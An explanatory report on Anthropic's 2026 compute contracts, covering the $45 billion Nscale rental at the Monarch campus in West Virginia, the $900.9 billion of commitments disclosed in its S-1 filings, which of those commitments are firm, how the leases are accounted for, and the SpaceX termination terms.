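# Anthropic's long-term compute commitments, its revenue and its stock market listing

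## What did Anthropic agree to buy for $45 billion?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, agreed in August 2026 to pay Nscale about $45 billion over six years for computing capacity at a site in West Virginia. Nscale is a two-year-old London company that builds data centres, fills them with Nvidia's AI chips and rents out the machines. At the time of the agreement, it had not yet started putting up the walls of the West Virginia building. The machines there are due to start running in late 2027.

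AI developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train new models and then to run them continuously for customers. "Compute" means these chips, the servers that hold them and the data centres that power and cool them. A developer can own its compute or rent it, and the Nscale deal is a rental. It is also a commitment, which is a signed promise to buy or lease compute in future. A commitment counts from the day it is signed, even if the customer has not started paying, so Anthropic could commit to $45 billion of compute more than a year before the machines would start running.

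Outsiders usually learn the details of such promises when a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO). Before an IPO in the United States, a company must file a registration document, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which covers the company's accounts, main contracts and risks. The regulator does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has a notice to that effect. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). It filed the public version on October 26, so outsiders had no prospectus to check when news of the Nscale deal broke in August. In November it sold shares at $83 each, raising $81 billion, according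 to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

### How the terms became public

Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion to rent about 460 megawatts of computing capacity for six years, in the first of three buildings planned for Nscale's Monarch campus. Nscale will equip the building with Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI hardware, which will begin to come online late in 2027. A building of this size fills up over months, and the reports give no date for the full 460 megawatts. Bloomberg News first reported the deal on August 26, citing people familiar with the matter, and Reuters reported it the same day in *Anthropic to pay Nscale $45 billion to rent AI computing power* (Babu, 2026). TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* is the fullest short account.

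Many trade publications printed the same terms within days, but their agreement adds little because nearly all of them took the terms from Bloomberg. Better evidence came from Aker (2026), an investment company that owns part of Nscale and has to report important news to the stock market. Aker announced on August 26 that Nscale had signed a contract worth around $45 billion at Monarch, but didn't name the customer. The contract was therefore certain, while Anthropic was still only the probable customer. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* made this distinction at the time, since Anthropic's name still came only from a person who had spoken to Reuters.

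Nscale removed the doubt on September 18, when it filed an S-1 for its own share offering. According to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026), the filing lists a series of agreements with Anthropic worth up to $44.6 billion. This is clearly the deal that the press had rounded to $45 billion, but the filing's wording is looser than the headlines, since "up to" makes the figure a maximum. It is hard to say what could bring the total below that, because Nscale had not disclosed how much of its contract value depends on construction milestones, available capacity or other conditions, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*.

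### What the money pays for

Anthropic is renting the use of computers, and electricity is one of the costs of running them. The 460 megawatts describe the size of the installation by the power it can draw. The industry measures data centres this way partly because a count of chips means little when each generation does far more work than the last. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* repeats Bloomberg's comparison with the simultaneous demand of about 345,000 American homes, which is correct but can give the impression that Anthropic has bought electricity.

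Electricity is a small part of the price. Spread evenly over six years, $45 billion is $7.5 billion a year, or about $16 million a year for each of the 460 megawatts of capacity. An installation drawing its full 460 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of the year would use about 4.03 billion kilowatt-hours, which means Anthropic would pay about $1.86 per kilowatt-hour. American power prices are on the order of 10 to 20 cents, and large industrial users often pay less. At 10 cents, a year's electricity would cost about $400 million, or some 5 per cent of what Anthropic pays.

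These figures are rough averages. Nobody has published the payment schedule, and the bills may well start low and rise as Nscale switches on more machines. Real installations also draw less than their maximum power for much of the time. At 80 per cent of full draw, the price would be about $2.33 per kilowatt-hour. Using Nscale's ceiling of $44.6 billion instead of the rounded $45 billion lowers the $1.86 only to about $1.85.

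Most of the remaining 95 per cent has to do with chips. TNW, citing planning documents, puts the cost of the whole campus and its power plant at about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. The campus is planned to reach about 1,350 megawatts, so Anthropic's 460 megawatts are roughly a third of it, which fits one building out of three. A third of the cost would be about $24 billion, including $16 billion for chips. Anthropic's payments over six years would then be roughly a little under twice the cost of building and equipping its share. The difference has to cover fuel, staff, repairs, interest and any profit for Nscale. This estimate could be off by a good deal, because the first building's cost may include site works that all three will use, and planning figures for projects like this tend to change.

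### The site in Mason County

The Monarch campus lies north of Point Pleasant, in Mason County, West Virginia. Two investors, Fidelis New Energy and 8090 Industries, set up American Intelligence & Power Corporation to develop the land. Nscale (2026) announced in March 2026 that it had agreed to buy that company, including a site of up to 2,250 acres. The same day, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for up to 1.35 gigawatts there, enough to fill the campus as now planned. A letter of intent outlines a deal that two companies hope to make, but usually doesn't commit either of them to it. Microsoft withdrew during the summer, and Anthropic took about a third of the capacity that Microsoft had considered.

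Monarch is attractive because it should not have to wait for a grid connection, which can take large data centres years to get. Nscale plans to generate its own power on the site from natural gas. *Mason County, WV Data Center* (Marcellus Drilling News, May 2026) describes a plan for three buildings and a total of 984 gas and diesel engines. Generating power on the site adds another large construction job, and unless Nscale also finds a grid connection, Anthropic's chips cannot start running before the engines do.

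Work has begun but is at an early stage. *Data Center Development Faces State Intervention For Failing To Prevent Flooding* (Schulz, 2026) reported that in July the state's Department of Environmental Protection found that stormwater had overwhelmed the construction site's drainage and erosion controls and contributed to flooding in a neighboring residential area. Two months later, more than three weeks after the Anthropic news, Nscale's site manager, Jason Bechtle, said that everything was going well and that crews were still doing civil work but were "nearing the point where we'll be going vertical" (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*). Nscale then had little more than a year, until late 2027, to put up the building, bring a power plant into service and install the machines.

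The power plant was still a proposal at the start of December. *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers* (Meadows, 2026), a commentary mostly friendly to the project, describes the department's preliminary review of a plant with 864 gas engines. The reviewers classed it as a "major source" of hazardous air pollutants because it could release up to about 619 short tons of them a year, nearly half of that formaldehyde. They also found that the plant can meet the air-quality rules that apply to it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, has since ranked Monarch among the country's largest potential data centre polluters. Meadows objects that the ranking is based on permitted maximums for a plant that has never run, and that actual emissions will depend on how Nscale operates it. That objection to the ranking is reasonable, but it does little to settle whether the engines will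 be running on time. The preliminary finding in the project's favour helps on that question, but it is not a final permit.

Local politics probably favour completion. The state treasurer's office estimates that Monarch and a second planned data centre could bring the county's schools about $90 million a year, and Channel Insider puts the number of construction jobs at 4,375.

A better reason for caution about the date is Nscale's size. At the end of August the company had five active sites totalling 55 megawatts, according to ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* (2026), so the building for Anthropic alone would have more than eight times the capacity Nscale was then running. The same article reports that by mid-November Nscale had brought two more sites into service and doubled its active AI chips to about 50,000, which is some reason for optimism, but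 its plans call for 461,000. When Nscale filed in September, it said that no lender or investor had yet committed financing for Anthropic's capacity. In November, Dobler (2026) reported in *Nscale braucht laut Prospekt für 2027 weitere Finanzierung*, citing the company's prospectus, that Nscale would need further funds for 2027.

### The "ahead of the IPO" story

Press coverage from late August into September linked the deal to Anthropic's coming share sale. Channel Insider put "Ahead of IPO" in its headline and wrote that dedicated capacity "clears the runway" for a stock market debut. The Energy Mag described a strategy of securing infrastructure before the offering. TNW called secured capacity "a story for the prospectus as much as for the engineers".

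The timing fits the idea that the listing was a reason for the deal. Anthropic had submitted its draft prospectus in June, two months before the deal came out, and a company that wants investors to believe in its growth has to show them where the compute will come from. But timing is most of the evidence, and none of these accounts quotes anyone at Anthropic giving the listing as a reason. Anthropic may simply have needed more compute. Earlier in the year it had admitted that surging demand put "inevitable strain" on its service and made Claude less reliable at busy times, as Channel Insider itself noted. It was also signing large contracts before it submitted the draft, including one announced in April with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for capacity that starts to arrive in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Monarch, like any data centre still to be built, could not relieve the strain in 2026,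 but a company short of compute would have been looking for 2027 capacity anyway.

If the signing was timed to a share sale, that sale is at least as likely to have been Nscale's as Anthropic's. Nscale had just lost Microsoft as the prospective tenant of its flagship site, and it planned to file for its own offering within weeks. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million. Nscale (2026) raised $2 billion from investors in March at a valuation of $14.6 billion, about a third of the value of the Anthropic contract it signed five months later. A contract of that size would be very useful in a prospectus. For Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion in May, it was one of many large purchases that year.

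### One contract among many

The "six years" in "six years of compute" is how long the contract lets Anthropic use one building, not how long that building could meet all its needs. Anthropic needs much more capacity. Its April agreement with Google and Broadcom is for "multiple gigawatts", which must mean at least two, so the Nscale capacity is less than a quarter of it. Verdict lists a $10 billion, six-year contract with a company called Volta for capacity in Norway, which Anthropic signed earlier in August, and a $5 billion agreement with the chipmaker AMD from July. Channel Insider also lists a 20-year, $9.1 billion deal with Riot Platforms, and TNW lists a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack.

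The $45 billion figure can cause confusion because it applies to more than one deal. In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns AI data centres, disclosed in its IPO filing that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. With lower fees in the first two months, the total is nearly $45 billion, as Verdict reported. This deal is separate from Monarch and covers data centres that were already running, including more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 in Memphis. At the full rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year, twice its average yearly payment to Nscale. Either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

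In October, Reuters cited one person familiar with the talks as saying that Nscale and Anthropic were discussing a new deal that could also be worth about $45 billion (quoted in Slashdot's *Nscale, Anthropic In Talks For New $45 Billion AI Cloud Deal*, 2026). If signed, the deal would add to the August contract and bring Anthropic's business with Nscale to about $90 billion. The August contract alone is about a twentieth of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments that Anthropic's filings disclosed by the time of its listing.

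## How much has Anthropic promised to spend on compute in all?

Anthropic's latest disclosed total is $900.9 billion, in an amendment to its S-1 dated November 10, 2026. It covers signed purchase and lease contracts, mostly for compute and related infrastructure, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In September, press reports had put the total at a little under $520 billion. Anthropic signed more contracts in between, but much of the difference comes from what each total counts.

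### The published totals

In September, The Information, a technology news site, added up the deals announced by then and got a total of up to $517 billion. At the end of the month, Reuters reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion over the next decade. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, since the first is based on public announcements and the second on a list of six partners in the draft.

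*Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) lists at least $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) and more than $20 billion for AMD. These come to $518.2 billion. The draft figure was too low as a count of everything Anthropic had signed, because it left out deals with Nscale and Lambda, an American cloud company, that the press had reported in August. It was also too high to be a minimum, because it included the most that Anthropic might pay xAI.

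On October 20, The Wall Street Journal reported from a newer draft that spending on compute could reach $750 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 compute plans are 'highly uncertain', analyst says* (Dina, 2026) divides this into more than $600 billion of future infrastructure costs that Anthropic already faced, including about $450 billion of cloud deals, and about $150 billion that deals still under negotiation could add. Those deals were unsigned, so the $150 billion was not yet a commitment.

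The Journal named contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that add up to $252 billion, which is only part of the $450 billion, as EconoTimes' *WSJ Reports Anthropic's Potential AI Computing Spend Could Reach $750 Billion* (2026) pointed out. Contracts with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda would make up the difference almost exactly, since they total about $200 billion based on figures in later filings. But the Journal described the cloud deals as running for seven to ten years, and these three are shorter.

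Anthropic left the total blank in its public S-1 of October 26, to fill in later. Reporters had to add up the parts themselves, and Fortune published two totals on the same day. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft made up $389.9 billion of this, and Nscale and Lambda would account for most of the remainder. "At least" is again too strong, because the sum counts the SpaceX commitment at its maximum.

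Including chip leases raises Kahn's total to as much as $750 billion. The S-1 lists $125.2 billion of these leases and gives a separate estimate of up to $150 billion for extra Google chips. Adding both to $475 billion gives $750.2 billion, so the higher total probably combines signed commitments with an estimate.

The other Fortune article, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), gives a total of $542 billion to $567 billion. This is the sum of $417 billion of contracts and $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The two Fortune totals overlap, but each includes amounts that the other doesn't.

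On November 2, Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank, putting it at $895.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that this figure combines purchase commitments and leases signed up to September 30 with those signed afterwards, so it includes deals from October. The November 10 amendment raised the total by $5.5 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, the day before it priced its shares, but $900.9 billion remained the latest total in press coverage. Some commentators still used the earlier figure, including the analyst Nick Patience, who wrote of roughly $895 billion on November 19.

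### New contracts and wider definitions

Nearly all of the growth in commitments over 2026 as a whole came from new contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports, from the accounts in the S-1, that on June 30, 2026 Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments to suppliers, nearly five times the $54.6 billion it had six months earlier. Over the same six months, signed leases for buildings or machines that Anthropic had not yet received rose from roughly $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Because these leases had not yet commenced, they appear in the notes to the accounts and not on the balance sheet. After June 30, new and amended agreements added about $245 billion of minimum obligations.

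Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's two measures overlap, so adding them could count some contracts twice. Even with any double counting included, they totaled about $105 billion at the end of 2025, less than an eighth of the November total.

The year-end figures also rule out the claim in Forlini's article that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with various providers on December 31, 2025, because they leave room for only about a quarter of that amount. Google's and Amazon's current contracts, two of the largest, date from March and April 2026. The date was probably misread. The audited accounts in the S-1 end on December 31, 2025, and companies usually describe contracts signed after that date in a separate note. The $417 billion probably comes from such a note, in which case it covers several contracts that Anthropic signed during 2026.

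Definitions mattered more to the change between September and November. On June 30, leases that had not yet started already totaled about twice the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in the September list. Unless the two drafts measured leases very differently, Anthropic had by then signed many leases that were not counted in the $518 billion.

Comparing the commitments supplier by supplier gives a rough idea of how much of the increase is new business and how much reflects a fuller count. From the September draft to the November 2 amendment, Google's minimum rose by $10.2 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and SpaceX's maximum by $36 billion, while Amazon's did not change. That is about $60 billion of new business with suppliers already on the list. Nscale and Lambda add another $79.5 billion. Together, these would bring the September total to about $657 billion, $238 billion short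 of $895.4 billion. The rest must consist of contracts that the draft's list of partners didn't cover, such as leases of data centres and power plants. Some of these may also be new, but given the size of the leases on June 30, most of the $238 billion probably reflects the fuller count.

Anthropic's commitment to SpaceX is the clearest case of real growth. Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month, then made further agreements with SpaceX up to October. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The maximum commitment rose from nearly $45 billion to $84.5 billion and then to $120.5 billion because Anthropic was renting more machines.

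The $900.9 billion may not include a further purchase of computing capacity based on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic has agreed to buy this capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic deploys it. Zinner notes that Anthropic keeps this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments, and Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, describes it as additional. If the $900.9 billion also excludes it, Anthropic's plans come to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion. This purchase may be the $150 billion deal that the Journal, a few days before the S-1 came out, described as under negotiation. The amounts are consistent, but nothing published confirms that they refer to the same purchase.

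However, Anthropic may never have to pay part of the total. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the November 2 filing, in which about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls under arrangements with unmet conditions or termination rights. It is also unclear whether SpaceX counts at its full $120.5 billion or only for the months that Anthropic cannot cancel. The $900.9 billion is the best single figure for how much Anthropic has signed for, but Anthropic could end up paying more or less.

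### Anthropic Direct

A large part of the total is for a programme called Anthropic Direct. In an ordinary cloud contract, a company such as Amazon supplies the building, power, chips and much of the software as one service. Under Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and run them, and Anthropic leases the chips inside. The data centres are for Anthropic's use, but it does not own them. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment of its own, a tiny sum compared with its leases.

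The programme lets Anthropic choose the building first and the chips later. Global Data Center Hub quotes the strategy from the S-1: "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". This makes sense because buildings and power connections can take years, while chips improve quickly and make up most of the cost. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia's and AMD's processors), so it can often wait to see which offers the best value when a building is ready.

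Anthropic gives two main reasons for the programme. It expects dedicated capacity to be cheaper in the long run, and plans to replace some of the short-term compute it rents at higher prices when demand is strong. It also wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell it compute but also compete with it in AI. These companies could put their own needs first when chips are scarce, or learn about Anthropic's business from what it buys.

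Forlini writes that Anthropic began making agreements for the programme around September 30, 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Global Data Center Hub's report that the programme's first data centre started operating earlier that year. September 30 is also the end of an accounting quarter, so it may be another disclosure date misreported as a signing date.

Forlini puts the rent for the chips at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. These may be largely the same leases as the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in the September draft, since Broadcom's equipment leases also run for five years. If so, the $36 billion difference would be interest, at a plausible rate of roughly 9 or 10 per cent a year assuming level payments. The leases may also have changed between the two drafts. Adding the two figures would be a mistake either way.

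Some of the power and data centre agreements run much longer, with initial terms of 20 years, which helps explain why the total stretches to 2045. If a building is leased for 20 years and its chips for five, Anthropic would have to pay for new chips three more times to keep using the building, and it hasn't signed for most of those chips yet. The $900.9 billion therefore doesn't include the full cost of using all the promised data centres until their leases end.

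### The suppliers

Google, Amazon and Microsoft together account for $276.2 billion of the minimum spending in the November 2 filing, or 31 per cent of the total at the time. Google's contract dates from March 2026, and Anthropic amended it several times up to October. An earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years, far above the $121.3 billion minimum over a little more than seven years. Zinner does not call the report wrong, because the two figures may cover different agreements. The extra TPU capacity could explain some of the difference.

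Lambda's contract became public a few days after Nscale's and looks very similar. CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026) reported a price of $35 billion for capacity in Nueces County, Texas, where Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing the data centre. Kitson's *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia* (2026) gives the length as six years, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) gives the size as roughly 350 megawatts. The filing has since confirmed the price, at $34.9 billion, but Patience reports that Anthropic may end the contract because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing the site.

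Anthropic's purchases of computing capacity under its July agreement with AMD should exceed $20 billion. Press lists often give $5 billion for the agreement, but that figure appears to refer to AMD's commitment to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

Less is public about the smaller suppliers. Anthropic's lease with TeraWulf, a data centre developer, is for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the firm's paper, takes the terms from a filing TeraWulf made in July. The sums for Volta and Fluidstack come from press reports, though Anthropic names Fluidstack in the S-1 as a company that develops and operates data centres for it.

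For the largest suppliers, the capacity figures come from Anthropic (2026), which described its recent agreements when it announced a funding round in May.

| Supplier | Sum | Capacity | Start and length | Where the sum comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 5 gigawatts, together with Broadcom | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Sean |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Parts of Colossus 1 and 2 | May 2026 into 2029 | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Zinner |
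| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Up to 5 gigawatts | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Sean |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | – | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Sean |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | About 460 megawatts | Late 2027, six years | Nscale's filing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | About 350 megawatts | Six years | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Cape Fear Advisors |
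| AMD | More than $20 billion (expected) | – | – | Draft filing, as reported by Almazora |
| Volta | $10 billion | Site in Norway | Six years | Press |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | – | – | Press, including TNW |
| TeraWulf | – | About 401 megawatts | 2027 to 2028, 20 years | – |
| Anthropic Direct chip leases | $125.2 billion, excluding interest | – | Five years | Anthropic's filing, as reported by Forlini |

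The rows cannot simply be added to get a total. Fluidstack builds data centres for Anthropic Direct, so its $50 billion may cover some of the same projects as the chip leases in the last row. The 5 gigawatts of Google capacity may also include chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom. The figures are a mix of minimums, maximums and expected amounts, and the press figure for Fluidstack may describe a planned investment more than a contract price.

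Dividing the sums by the capacities does not always give reliable prices either. It works fairly well for Nscale and Lambda, whose contracts both come to between $16 million and $17 million a year per megawatt. Both are six-year rentals of Nvidia machines, so this was probably roughly the going rate in August 2026. Amazon's minimum, spread evenly, is about $11 billion a year. At Nscale's price, that would rent fewer than 700 megawatts of the 5 gigawatts that Amazon might supply. Amazon's own chips may cost less, but they are unlikely to cost only a seventh as much, so Anthropic would probably have to pay well above the minimum if it took all the capacity.

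Nscale's $44.6 billion is about 5 per cent of the $900.9 billion and nearly the same as Microsoft's minimum. *Nscale, Anthropic Talks Point to Second $45bn Compute Deal* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the second Nscale deal was still under discussion in October. That deal cannot explain the November 10 increase, which was only $5.5 billion. If Anthropic signed it at around $45 billion, Nscale's share would rise to about 9 per cent. The existing contract depends on financing that Nscale still has to find. If the whole $44.6 billion is part of the $213.8 billion of conditional or terminable commitments, it makes up about a fifth of them.

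## Which of these promises must be paid whatever happens?

Anthropic's firmest commitments are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it must pay a combined minimum of $276.2 billion even if it uses none of their capacity. For most of its other commitments, payment starts only when a supplier delivers chips, a building or working computers, and some of those contracts could end before then.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing is conditional or open to termination, which leaves $681.6 billion, or 76 per cent, as a rough count of the firm commitments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) gives a lower count, based on AIStockWire's ledger of signed AI compute contracts. It lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. The ledger includes only $671.5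 billion of Anthropic contracts, so much of the gap between the two counts probably comes from leases it doesn't cover. The firm part is therefore likely between $440 billion and $680 billion.

The table ranks the commitments from firmest to loosest.

| Commitment | Sum | What starts payment | What ends the duty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud minimums (Google, Amazon, Microsoft) | At least $276.2 billion | The contract period; the minimum is due regardless of use | A serious breach that the supplier fails to fix; at Microsoft, also non-delivery |
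| Broadcom chip leases | $161.2 billion | Handover of the chips | The end of the five-year term; early exits not public |
| Dedicated buildings and power | No separate total | Handover of the site or start of supply | The end of the term, in some cases 20 years; early exits not public |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Monthly, as SpaceX delivers capacity | 90 days' notice from either side, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |
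| Nscale, Lambda and AMD | About $100 billion | Delivery, once conditions such as financing are met | Failure of a condition, at least for Lambda |
| Extra Google chip capacity, 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion (estimate) | Delivery and deployment | Unmet deployment conditions could reduce the sum |

### Minimum payments to the cloud companies

The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer owes a minimum sum even if it doesn't use the capacity. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, Anthropic must make a "true-up" payment if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it had bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion. Zinner notes that the true-up is subject to adjustments and exceptions. These could matter a good deal if, for instance, they lower the minimum when a supplier delivers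 late.

Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a material breach and doesn't fix it. A fall in demand for Claude or in the market price of compute would not be enough. Under Microsoft's contract, Anthropic can also cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

The minimums protect the cloud companies if Anthropic's demand is weak, but not if the companies fail to build the capacity. As Sean points out, they earn the money only as they deliver. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the AI chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. Nobody has linked that capacity to Anthropic's contract, but the delay shows that the right to cancel undelivered blocks could be useful.

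### Chips for five years, power for twenty

Anthropic's chip leases with Broadcom are probably almost as firm. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of these fees with interest-bearing notes instead of cash, which postpones the payments without cancelling them. Anthropic probably can't return the chips early, because a lessor that buys this much equipment for one customer needs the rent to recover its cost.

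*Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the public S-1 in October put these leases at $161.2 billion, the same as in the September draft. The leases therefore don't seem to have changed between the two versions, which makes it more likely that the $125.2 billion reported by Fortune is for the same leases without interest.

Anthropic's commitments for buildings and power last much longer, in some cases 20 years. Payments under the 20-year commitments rise every year, according to Global Data Center Hub. The annual increase isn't public, but at 3 per cent the payment in the last year would be about 75 per cent higher than in the first. Some planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to pay the fuel costs with no cap. Higher gas prices could therefore raise its bill above what it expected,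 even if it uses only as much power as it planned.

Two smaller promises add to the exposure. Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of a power purchase contract held by an American data centre operator, so it may have to pay if the operator doesn't. It has also publicly promised, with no stated limit, to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centres, including the cost of new grid equipment.

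If demand for AI fell sharply in the early 2030s, Anthropic could let its chip leases run out within a few years, but the bills for buildings and power would continue into the 2040s. Global Data Center Hub argues that the power developer also faces more risk than the chip lessor. The lessor has some security because it can take its chips back, while a gas plant built for one group of data centres depends on the tenant continuing to pay.

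There is a good case for accepting the mismatch. A developer needs a long contract to finance a power plant, and a building with power should remain useful through several generations of chips. Committing to 20 years of today's chips would be much worse, since they will probably be obsolete long before then. Anthropic would lose less on the long leases in a downturn if it could sublet the space, but it is unclear from public accounts of the leases whether it could.

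The published total of $900.9 billion may leave out some of the later rent on TeraWulf's 20-year lease in Kentucky. TeraWulf will start delivering the space in late 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so 20 years from delivery would end in late 2047 at the earliest. But the payments in the total end in 2045, according to press reports. If the total does include all the rent, the 2045 date must apply only to some of the contracts.

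### Why most of this is not on the balance sheet

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of signed leases that were not on its balance sheet. This is normal under ASC 842, the American accounting standard for leases, because a lease goes on the balance sheet only once the supplier has handed over the asset.

When Anthropic signs a lease, it commits to paying future rent, and the supplier commits to providing the future use of a machine. Neither has done its part yet, so Anthropic records no debt or asset.

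A commitment to buy cloud services also stays off the balance sheet, but for longer. Anthropic records the cost as it receives the service, along with any unpaid bills. A ten-year cloud contract therefore never appears as one large debt, even if Anthropic has no practical way out of it.

A lease starts when the supplier makes the chips available for use. Anthropic then records a debt equal to the present value of the rent it still owes (the total reduced to allow for interest). It also records an asset of about the same size for the right to use the chips.

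Suppose Anthropic leases a batch of chips for $100 million a year for five years, paying at the end of each year, and the interest rate is 9 per cent. It records nothing when it signs the lease. When it receives the chips, it records a debt of about $389 million and a matching asset, even though it will pay $500 million in total. About $35 million of the first payment is interest, and the other $65 million reduces the debt to $324 million.

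Interest makes a bigger difference to long leases. At 9 per cent, each dollar of level payments becomes about 78 cents of recorded debt if spread over five years, and about 46 cents if spread over 20. Companies usually disclose leases that have not started as a plain sum of future payments. If Anthropic did so, the $321.4 billion will add much less than that to its recorded debts, and in stages, because the leases start between 2026 and 2028.

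A cloud contract, whatever it is called, can count as a lease if the customer controls particular machines that the supplier cannot freely replace. Nscale's contract covers the capacity of a specific building, so it could be either a lease or a service. Anthropic will record a large debt when Nscale hands over the machines if the contract is a lease, or record the cost gradually over six years if it is a service.

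Capital spending is an even worse guide to how much is being built. Anthropic reported $482 million of capital spending for the first half of 2026, which would pay for only 9 megawatts at Monarch's planned cost of about $53 million per megawatt. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the same period was $8.9 billion, more than 18 times as much.

The missing capital spending is in other companies' accounts. Nscale, for example, will have to pay for the chips at Monarch. Anthropic will then pay to use them, but those payments won't count as its capital spending. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic expects more of its future investment to take the form of capital spending and other commitments, including leases. Its capital spending figure may therefore grow, but it will remain a poor measure as long as Anthropic rents most of its compute.

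### The SpaceX exit

The SpaceX agreement shows that a large headline figure may not be a firm commitment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either company could leave with 90 days' notice under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026.

SpaceX's final prospectus in June added that the right to give notice began after three months. Either side could therefore have ended the deal by early November, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

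SpaceX also cited the right to leave when the regulator's staff asked whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements with its own registration statement. A company generally has to file a contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that the agreements did not meet that test, because either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and SpaceX could easily find other customers or use the machines itself. Leaving therefore does not seem to have carried a penalty, at least in June.

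The later deals kept the right to cancel, but Anthropic must now wait longer to use it. In September, either side could still cancel most of the terms on 90 days' notice, according to a Reuters report retold in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. The October S-1 described separate agreements with fixed periods ending in January and March 2027. Once an agreement's fixed period ends, either company can cancel it with 90 days' notice.

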